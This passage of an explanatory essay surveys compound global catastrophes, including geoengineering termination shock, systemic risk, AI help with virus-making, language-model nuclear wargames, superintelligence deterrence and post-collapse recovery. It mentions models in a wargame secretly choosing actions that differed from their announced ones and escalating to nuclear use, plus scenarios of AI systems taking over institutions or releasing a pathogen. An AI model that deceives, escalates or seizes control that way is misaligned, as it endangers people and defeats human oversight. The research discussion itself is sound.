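| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 100% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Adding a third layer of defence makes total failure ten times less likely if the layers fail independently. When a fifth of the failures are shared, the third layer reduces the chance of total failure only from 2.64% to 2.05%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 2%. Halving the shared fraction to 10% would reduce that chance more than adding the third layer does, even though each layer would still fail as often as before.

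Nobody has seen enough failures of humanity's defences to estimate β, but possible shared causes are easier to identify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define risk factors as events or conditions that weaken the layers of defence without themselves threatening immediate extinction, and give bad global governance as an example. Fear of blame may be another. They point out that the prospect of punishment deters people from dangerous activities but also encourages them to hide the ones they have started. A laboratory that conceals its accidents makes the next one harder to prevent and delays the response if a pathogen escapes.

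A failure can also lead people to repair their defences. Ord notes in his update that COVID-19 revealed weak global institutions and poor preparation, but also led to advances in making vaccines. Anyone who considered only the weaknesses in 2020 would have overestimated the danger from a second pandemic a few years later. The beta-factor model leaves out such repairs because it describes failures at a single time. It fits best when disasters come too close together for people to learn anything in between.

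### Three ways in which disasters combine

Animal species often die out from several causes at once. The black-footed ferret is endangered because it lost its habitat and because hunting and plague reduced its prey, the prairie dog. The writer Ozy Brennan used such cases to argue that people should pay attention to dangers that could cause human extinction only in combination, and distinguished three kinds.

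Several misfortunes may together cause an extinction that none of them would have caused alone. In Brennan's example, a nuclear war kills everyone outside New Zealand, and the people there have trouble adjusting. A pandemic and a series of natural disasters then reduce their numbers until too few remain to sustain a population.

One event may also cause another that would not otherwise have happened, which is a cascade in the strict sense. For example, climate change could create international tensions that lead to a world war.

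Finally, a catastrophe may need two failures at the same time. Brennan imagines an AI system, somewhat more intelligent than people, that orders a deadly virus from a laboratory whose staff don't recognize what they are making. Careful screening would have prevented the catastrophe. Such combinations are the easiest to prevent because people need to correct only one of the two failures. In the New Zealand example, by contrast, preventing one misfortune would only leave the survivors a little better prepared for the others.

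Alexey Turchin, who also writes about global risks, drew a map of "double scenarios" showing how pairs of global catastrophes could interact. Ten kinds of catastrophe make 45 pairs, or 90 if the order matters, as it often does. If a pandemic followed a nuclear war, hospitals would already be in ruins, but if the pandemic came first, people would already have dispersed or stocked up on food when the war began. Listing the pairs helps people notice possibilities they had missed, but someone still has to work out how each one would unfold.

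### The geoengineering double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines one pair of linked risks, in a scenario that starts with an attempt to avert a disaster. As the climate warms, extreme weather becomes more common, or scientists see signs that a major ice sheet is about to collapse. Governments respond by injecting particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the surface. This is a form of geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the Earth's natural systems. Studies cited in the paper suggest that the technology could be ready in roughly ten years and might cost as little as several billion dollars a year.

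The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so people have to keep replacing them. The particles don't remove greenhouse gases, so if emissions continue, the gap widens between the actual temperature and what it would be without them. Everyone then has a strong reason to keep the programme going, and they probably would while society works normally.

If a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster leaves people unable to replenish the particles that cool the planet, the remaining particles fall and the temperature climbs towards the level it would have reached without them. In computer simulations, the planet warms by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time of the study. The longer greenhouse gas emissions have continued, the faster the temperature rises.

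The survivors of the first disaster now have to grow food in this climate. Baum and colleagues imagine isolated farming communities that have used up their fertilizer and fuel and work by hand. People lived like that for most of history, so these communities might manage in a stable climate, and they could cope with some heatwaves by storing grain in good years or trading with other regions. Rapid change is harder to deal with, because a crop that suits a region might fail there a few years later. The farmers would not have the climate science to predict this or, perhaps, the right seeds to adapt. In extreme cases, no existing crop would survive a whole growing season.

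Baum and colleagues call this part of their analysis crude and exploratory. They think the survivors might adapt and rebuild, but they cannot rule out human extinction.

How large the first disaster must be to stop the programme depends on who runs it. If one country runs it alone, a local collapse could stop it, but other countries could take over and phase out the particles slowly. If many capable countries run it together, the collapse would have to be enormous. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because both left major industrial countries such as the United States with their technology intact. Sceptics add that the disaster would have to be oddly specific, stopping every country from flying aircraft or balloons for months yet leaving enough people alive for the warming to matter.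 *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) reports continuing disagreement over how bad a sudden end to the cooling would be and how well people could manage it, with views extending as far as the collapse of global society.

Baum and colleagues propose deciding whether to use the method by choosing the course with the lower probability of permanently destroying advanced civilization. With invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that something else causes a global collapse while the programme is running, and that the survivors would fail to recover in 20% of cases with gradual warming and 40% with sudden warming. The programme then adds one percentage point of existential risk, so it is worth having only if it reduces the existential risk from climate change itself by more than one point.

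Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that sudden warming is worse for survivors could be wrong. A society that had kept its climate stable might be stronger when the first disaster struck. Some of the worst effects of warming, such as the collapse of ice sheets, also happen only after a long period of high temperatures, and survivors might restart the programme before then.

This remedy needs constant upkeep, so if another disaster interrupts the work, it fails when people are least able to replace it. Mirrors in orbit would cool the Earth without this problem, though they would cost several trillion dollars and might not be feasible. Cutting emissions also avoids it, because there would be less greenhouse gas to warm the planet if society collapsed. Baum and colleagues also favour communities that could feed themselves through a global catastrophe, which would help whatever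 its cause.

### Nuclear winter on a stressed planet

If the first disaster is a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth just as the end of geoengineering began to warm it, and the two effects would partly cancel out for a while. But the smoke would act faster and would later clear, so Baum and colleagues expect a sharp fall in temperature followed by a rapid rise. This might be at least as hard to survive as the warming alone.

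Even without geoengineering, a nuclear winter during intense global warming could produce a more moderate average temperature than either would alone. A second catastrophe can therefore offset some of the harm from the first, but here it would offset only the temperature change. Smoke would also block sunlight that crops need, and it would not bring back lost species or soils.

Florian Ulrich Jehn examines how nuclear winter and overstepped planetary boundaries could compound each other. His chapter appears in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, the proceedings of a 2023 conference. Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on human pressures on the environment, such as climate change and biodiversity loss, beyond which the Earth may become less stable and hospitable. A nuclear winter would severely harm farming even on a healthy planet. If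 people had already exceeded several of these limits, plants and animals would also be less able to withstand the cold and spread again afterwards.

### Hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) offer a general account of such combinations in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. They use the death of at least 10% of the world's population as a rough benchmark for a global catastrophe. They argue that much of the earlier literature equated each risk with a hazard, the event that starts the damage. An asteroid is a hazard, but the number of people it would kill also depends on how societies grow and transport food.

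A society's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. Amplification is the growth of the damage beyond the direct impact. In March 2021, a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and caused billions of dollars in lost trade. Similarly, after a nuclear war, more people might starve because of the resulting cooling than die in the explosions.

The fourth element, latent risk, lies dormant until conditions change. Arnscheidt and colleagues give geoengineering as an example. A geoengineering programme creates a danger of sudden warming as soon as it begins, but the warming happens only if the programme stops. Ordinary progress may also create latent risks. For example, forgetting how to farm without machines does no harm until the machines fail.

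The framework suggests why very different hazards may have become more dangerous together. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe three trends that increase vulnerability:

- People and goods move around the world more than before. The yearly number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019, which helps a disease spread.
- Many things have become less diverse. Food production, for example, relies increasingly on a small number of staple grains, companies and countries.
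- Most people now depend for their survival on advanced technology, including industrial farming, and on systems so complex that no individual fully understands them.

These trends continue partly because they bring benefits. A farm that grows only the best variety of wheat earns more in a normal year, and its owner bears only a small part of the harm if that variety fails everywhere. Governments have done little to change these incentives. Hazards involve similar incentives, since a company can profit from fossil fuels or a state can gain security from nuclear weapons while most of the danger falls on others. Arnscheidt and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of one global catastrophic risk, to which many things contribute, instead of a list of separate risks.

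Greater connection protects people against small shocks, because a country with a bad harvest can buy grain elsewhere, but it may make large shocks worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a comparison with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

This complicates the most natural objection to the framework, that modern societies have absorbed most of their recent shocks. ALLFED describes two shocks that arrived together, when COVID-19 spread while many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were suffering one of their worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns kept workers from moving about, and the combination put far more stress on the world's food supply than either event might have done alone. Global society nevertheless survived. A robust system would have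 absorbed these shocks, but so would the tied ladders, up to the point where they fell. The record is therefore evidence against the claim that moderate disasters usually cascade into global ones, but it is much weaker evidence about very large disasters.

Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that their framework is not a complete causal model, and that talk of a global system can obscure the choices of particular people. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead the development of AI. They also describe the subject as deeply uncertain, because people cannot list all the possible outcomes or agree on how likely they are. The framework can help identify weaknesses, such as dependence on a few kinds of grain, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability that one catastrophe will follow another.

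### An attempt to put numbers on cascades

Almost no data exist on global catastrophes that strike together, so any estimates of them depend heavily on assumptions. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) attempts to model combinations of disasters up to 2075. The researchers wrote five stories, about runaway AI, synthetic biology, climate change, a world war, and a long boom that ends in collapse. They translated each story into curves for 19 indicators, including economic output and trade.

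The historical values of the indicators are measurements from outside sources such as the World Bank and the United Nations, and typically cover 10 to 50 years. The researchers extended these trends to 2075, which assumes that they will continue for at least as long as the period the data cover. They also assumed the sizes of the shocks. A "high" impact changes an indicator's yearly growth rate by 50%, a "medium" one by 30% and a "low" one by up to 10%. Under a medium shock, an economy growing at 3% a year would typically slow to 2.1%. The researchers based the length of the damage on the Great Depression of the 1930s, assuming that the effects would last about a decade and be worst in the first five to seven years.

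In the model, the world recovers from even a deeply catastrophic single event within 25 years, but if several catastrophes happen close together around 2050, it doesn't recover by 2075. Most of this difference comes from the researchers' assumptions, which made a recovery from combined disasters very unlikely. For single disasters, they usually assumed slower growth followed by a rebound, while for combinations they made growth negative and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075. In the worst scenario, where all the disasters happen, they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

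The number of disasters needed to put humanity on a path towards extinction also varies within the paper. The abstract gives three to five, assuming a modest interaction between them. In the discussion, severe effects began only with five to seven disasters when two together doubled the damage, and with fewer when the researchers assumed a stronger interaction. The conclusion gives two or more. The number thus depends on how strongly the disasters reinforce one another, which nobody has measured.

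The researchers acknowledge that they modelled economic decline rather than deaths, and that even their worst scenario did not reach extinction. They believe this makes their results conservative. Economic output is also a poor guide to some existential catastrophes. In the story about runaway AI, global output rises steeply throughout, even though attempts to stop AI systems from taking over key institutions fail and a small governing class of humans merged with machines emerges by 2070.

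## Can AI set off or worsen other catastrophes?

AI could help cause a catastrophe without a superintelligence taking control. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for policymakers, describes AI as worsening existing dangers, including cyberattacks, faked media and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI might help people make a pathogen, mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis, give states a reason to attack each other, or gradually weaken the institutions that hold a society together. Researchers have studied the first two dangers with a randomized trial of AI's help with laboratory work and simulations of nuclear crises, but the case for the last two rests on argument and imagined scenarios.

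### Help with making a virus

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, outscore experts on some written biology tests. A beginner using one might therefore be able to do work that used to require years of training. But written tests don't measure whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish, and much of that skill is hard to put into words.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested how much language models help in practice. The participants were 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to search the internet without language models and 77 to use both.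 The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any techniques beyond laboratory safety or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five without them (6.6%) did so. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

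The models do seem to have helped with parts of the work. Among people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances, but the estimated probability that they helped is 85.5%.

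Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the central tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which gave the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

The conversation records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong sequences and materials when people had to choose DNA fragments, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

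A company that tests its own models can reach a more worrying conclusion without contradicting this trial. Its models may be newer, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialized biology systems have since become much better at analysing sequences, which is where their participants got stuck. The company may also be considering experts, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so the same model might help them far more than it helps beginners. Finally, a company deciding on safeguards has to ask whether it can rule out serious help, and a trial can only show help large enough to detect. A null result doesn't rule out a doubling of the odds if the trial would miss one about two times in three. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

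The trial could also overstate the danger in some ways. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and the participants never had to combine the steps into a single project. Someone who passed all five tasks would still be a long way from making a weapon.

The trial couldn't measure how AI affects the number of people who try, because it paid everyone to take part. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of people who try, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high.

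### Advice in a nuclear crisis

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The AI Frontiers article predicts that AI will instead make war more likely by fuelling an arms race, causing miscalculation and speeding up events until people can't keep pace.

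Human control offers limited protection if AI systems supply the information. For example, an early-warning system could mistake a harmless rocket for an attack and alert officers who have only a few minutes to check, while a second system drafts a list of possible responses for the president. The president would still give the order, but would base it on a false alarm and a list written by software. Better analysis could also catch a false alarm that tired officers would have believed, and FAS counts improved data analysis and forecasting among the benefits of military AI. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of such a mistake depends on how reliable the systems are and how much time they leave for checking.

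Researchers have begun to study what language models recommend in these situations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent had no way of knowing.

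In 95% of the games, both sides resorted to nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations, but they didn't necessarily use the weapons. The table shows how often each model went as far as using tactical (battlefield) weapons, threatening strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland, or fighting an all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Tactical use or beyond | Strategic threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
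|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A similar accident during a border skirmish would probably have left both sides a chance to stop.

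GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear moves.

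These rates are alarming, but the game's design may have raised them. The game always produced a winner, and its instructions described one of the leaders as willing to take risks. No people played it for comparison. An earlier experiment that Jensen and colleagues cite compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

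Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They asked eight models each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. On escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model most likely to recommend a strike, did so in 1.9% of cases.

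A long game gives a model more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does, which could explain part of the gap between the two studies. If the turns are independent, a 2% chance per turn adds up to 26% over 15 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. This is still well below the 64% to 86% in the table. The rest probably comes from the pressure of a contest where each side responds to the other, and from differences in the models and options.

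The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. A leader in a crisis may not have time to ask more than once, and so would not see that the same system might answer differently. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea, and three became more inclined towards them when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Neither study included a human decision-maker who could ignore the advice, so their rates are not probabilities of nuclear war.

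### War over who builds superintelligence

AI might also cause a war because states want to stop each other from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a country would fear for its survival if a rival came close to having the only superintelligence, and would sabotage the rival's project, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles if necessary. If every country expected this, none would race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

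Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives each a probability, on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
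- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM holds back American AI. The same numbers give a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That need not mean war, because the United States might continue its work in underground data centres. But in these cases an attempt at deterrence could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Delaney's figures are personal judgements, and he notes that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

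AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies a weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on prevention. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it, but under MAIM, a state whose warnings fail has to attack a nuclear-armed country that hasn't attacked anyone.

The saboteur also has to decide when to strike. AI improves gradually, so unlike a missile launch, a country's progress might never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. It could, for example, enlarge its data centres a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, as they do when Russian aircraft approach the airspace of NATO countries. The saboteur could also start with small cyberattacks and escalate in steps to show how seriously it takes the matter. This leaves time to negotiate,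 but each step brings it closer to the missile strikes and nuclear explosions at the top of Delaney's list of possible attacks.

Good security could increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage in secret, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile attacks and would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with less than the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also makes theft easier. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thinks that stolen models could allow China to keep up with the United States. China would then have less reason to attack, but more actors would have a dangerous technology.

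*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the proposal published by AI Frontiers, argues that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these tensions whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. If so, MAIM should be judged by comparing a race with agreed limits to a race without them. The main question is whether announcing the doctrine makes an attack more or less likely. Clear limits could prevent a misunderstanding. But missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside what governments now consider acceptable, and a doctrine that treats them as normal might remove an inhibition that currently prevents them.

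Such a war could start even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as a government believes it is possible. Doubt could therefore prevent the war. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government would also have less reason to strike early if it trusted its nuclear arsenal to survive whatever a superintelligence could do. Delaney and Wildeford both consider it plausible that an arsenal would survive.

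### Many smaller harms

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who warn of extinction from AI seldom describe the steps that lead there from present systems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a sequence that doesn't require superintelligence. Many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this an accumulative risk, as distinct from a decisive risk, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover destroys humanity's prospects.

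Her scenario takes place in 2040. AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere, and several problems have been growing for years:

- Personalized propaganda and faked recordings make it almost impossible for people to agree on facts.
- Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
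- Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly, and people stop saying what they think.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own emergency to help the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may collapse for good.

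The cyberattack is only the last of many causes. If engineers had stopped it, another shock could have had the same effect on such a fragile society. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different precautions for the two types of risk: central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and many regulators who watch their own sectors and share signs of trouble for accumulative risks.

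Some links in this scenario are better supported than others. Cyberattacks on power grids are easy to imagine. But the private laboratories, in her account, have minimal expertise, and the trial by Hong and colleagues only weakly supports the idea that AI can make up for that. Her own example of the danger doesn't show it either, because it is a study in which specialists at a pharmaceutical company used machine learning to explore toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX.

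Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent; economies everywhere recovered from the disruption of COVID-19, for example.

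In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales independently examines a similar danger. He uses "polycrisis" for a set of harms that interact and so do more damage together than they would separately. He assumes that many governments and companies continue to share power, that AI changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions exclude the usual stories of an AI takeover. In his model, AI will do harm in several distinct ways, the harms will make each other much worse, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

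The claim about separate harms is the easiest to support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons, along with accidents in critical systems and the loss of jobs or wages to automation. One real example is the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The damage was serious but many orders of magnitude smaller than a global catastrophe, so the argument depends almost entirely on the other two claims. Bales concentrates on how things could go wrong and openly sets aside the possibility that AI will improve cyber defence more than it helps attackers, because he wants to show only that the danger is plausible enough to study.

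Many moderate harms become irreversible only if they accumulate faster than people can repair them. Suppose that AI does five units of damage a year (the numbers are invented) and that people repair a quarter of all outstanding damage each year. The damage levels off at 20 units, when yearly repairs equal the new damage. Now suppose the harms interact, so that distrust and unemployment make everything harder to fix and people repair only a tenth each year. The damage then levels off at 50 units. The interaction makes the lasting damage two and a half times as large, but people would still gradually repair it if AI stopped doing new harm.

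The loss becomes permanent only if repair stops altogether or the damage keeps renewing itself after the original causes have gone, and only if this happens in every region that could otherwise send help. A large number of harms does not by itself make the loss permanent, and ten problems that people can fix are less likely to do so than one that destroys their means of fixing anything.

A collapse like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario would also remove some of its own causes, because data centres without electricity cannot be used to produce propaganda, trade shares or watch citizens. A lasting tyranny has no such limit, because its rulers would keep the surveillance systems running and use them to prevent any repair. Gradual harm from AI may therefore be more likely to end in a permanent bad order than in permanent collapse. Bales names extreme concentration of power and the systemic disempowerment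 of humanity as dangers to take seriously alongside an AI takeover. Since he assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, such an order would have to grow out of competition between many powers, and there is little evidence so far that it would.

### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic

Lists of global risks usually give each danger its own heading. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organization RAND, examines AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It finds that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably grow further in the coming decade. These dangers can overlap. If terrorists used a language model to design a virus, the resulting pandemic would belong under both AI and pandemics.

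This example uses invented numbers. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, a misaligned AI takes over in 100, with no pandemic involved. In another 70, people cause an existential catastrophe with an engineered pathogen. AI helped them in 30 of those 70, but they would have succeeded without it in 20 of the 30. The total risk is 17%. The table shows the effect of counting the AI-assisted pandemics in different ways.

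| Method | AI | Pathogens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under AI | 13% | 4% | 17% |
| Count them under pathogens | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Count them under both | 13% | 7% | 20% |
| Count what removing each danger would prevent | 11% | 7% | 18% |

The pandemics can go under either heading, but counting them under both overstates the total by 3 points. This is easy to do by accident, for example by adding an estimate from AI researchers to one from biologists when both include the same pandemics.

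The last row shows what a precaution would achieve. Removing the danger from AI would prevent the 100 takeovers and the 10 pandemics that depended on AI's help, but not the 20 that would have happened without it. Removing the danger from pathogens would prevent all 70 pandemics. As with war and pathogens, the two figures overlap, because both include the 10 pandemics that either precaution would prevent.

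If AI makes an attempt to start a pandemic R times as likely to succeed, a fraction 1 − 1/R of AI-assisted pandemics would not have happened without it. That fraction is a third in the example, where R is 1.5. It would be 30% with Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42, and 62% at the top of their interval. Their result is about students growing cells, so applying it to terrorists is a big leap, and the formula also assumes that AI doesn't increase the number of people who try. Even so, if AI helps only modestly, attributing every AI-assisted pandemic to it would probably exaggerate its contribution.

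The calculation changes if a misaligned AI system releases the virus on its own initiative. The pandemic would not have happened without AI, so all of the risk depends on AI. It may depend less on biology, because a superintelligence might look for another weapon if laboratories refused to make the virus, while a group of terrorists might have no other way to kill on that scale.

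## After which catastrophes could the survivors recover?

Survivors of a pandemic will need the same things to rebuild whether terrorists or an AI system released the virus. There have to be enough of them to raise children and divide the work. They need knowledge, in their heads or in books, and they need farmland, raw materials and machines. They also have to be free of any opponent still trying to kill or control them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a recovered civilization could differ from today's, as long as people could still build a viable future.

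Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a takeover by misaligned AI would leave people with very different combinations of these four things:

| Condition | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough people | Very probably, mainly in the Southern Hemisphere | Probably, if isolated communities escape | Anywhere from billions to none |
| Knowledge | Many libraries and experts gone | Books intact, many experts dead | Intact, but perhaps out of reach |
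| Resources and industry | Cities in ruins, farming hard for up to ten years | Intact, but short of workers | Intact, but under the AI's control |
| No continuing opponent | Yes, unless fighting resumes | Yes, unless the attackers or the microbe persist | No |

### How many survivors are enough?

*Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else on what would happen after a collapse. Rodriguez researched three catastrophes for the Forethought Foundation and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation, assuming no second catastrophe followed.

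| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, after a war that also used biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, for example, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

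Food is a harder problem. If half the population died and the farms, power stations and water systems stopped, the remaining food would feed the billions of survivors for only several months to a year. Rodriguez expects people to fight over it until so few are left that the food lasts longer, perhaps up to a decade. During this "grace period", survivors could learn to farm, fish or hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people today are already subsistence farmers. She cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers or as many as 3 billion subsistence farmers, so even a return to hunting and gathering would leave far more people than the genetic minimum.

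Her other main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The probability that all 80 die out, and humanity with them, is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction is 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to imagine that groups of this size would be so fragile. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This threshold is well above the genetic minimum because a drought or a failed harvest could kill the few remaining groups.

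The calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the danger if they aren't. A shared cause raises the risk, as it does for layers of defence. If there is also a 5% chance that something, such as a microbe that persists in the soil, kills every group, the probability of extinction in the first example rises from 1 in 5,000 to just over 5%.

Rodriguez also recorded how long she worked on each part of the analysis, including about an hour on whether 800,000 people could survive droughts, storms and disease in the following decades. Her judgements are therefore informed guesses, and she presents them as a first step.

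### What war and plague leave behind

Estimates of the deaths from a nuclear war depend mainly on how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review from the University of Cambridge, cites a study estimating that over 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and over 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Another team of scientists expects less soot and a milder effect.

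In the severe case, the models that Rodriguez uses show temperatures falling by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming would probably remain possible in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and Central Africa. Elsewhere, people would have to fish or produce food in ways that don't depend on the weather. The cooling would last one to ten years, after which ordinary farming would become possible again.

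Large areas would also remain habitable despite the radiation. A 1983 study found that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would put lethal fallout on about 30% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales the figure down to 7.5%. Billions of people could still live in the affected area, since 95% of the population lives on a tenth of the land. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one.

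If Australia were the only place left to live, one more war, or even a severe natural disaster, might kill all the survivors. Rodriguez thinks the survivors are very unlikely to be so concentrated.

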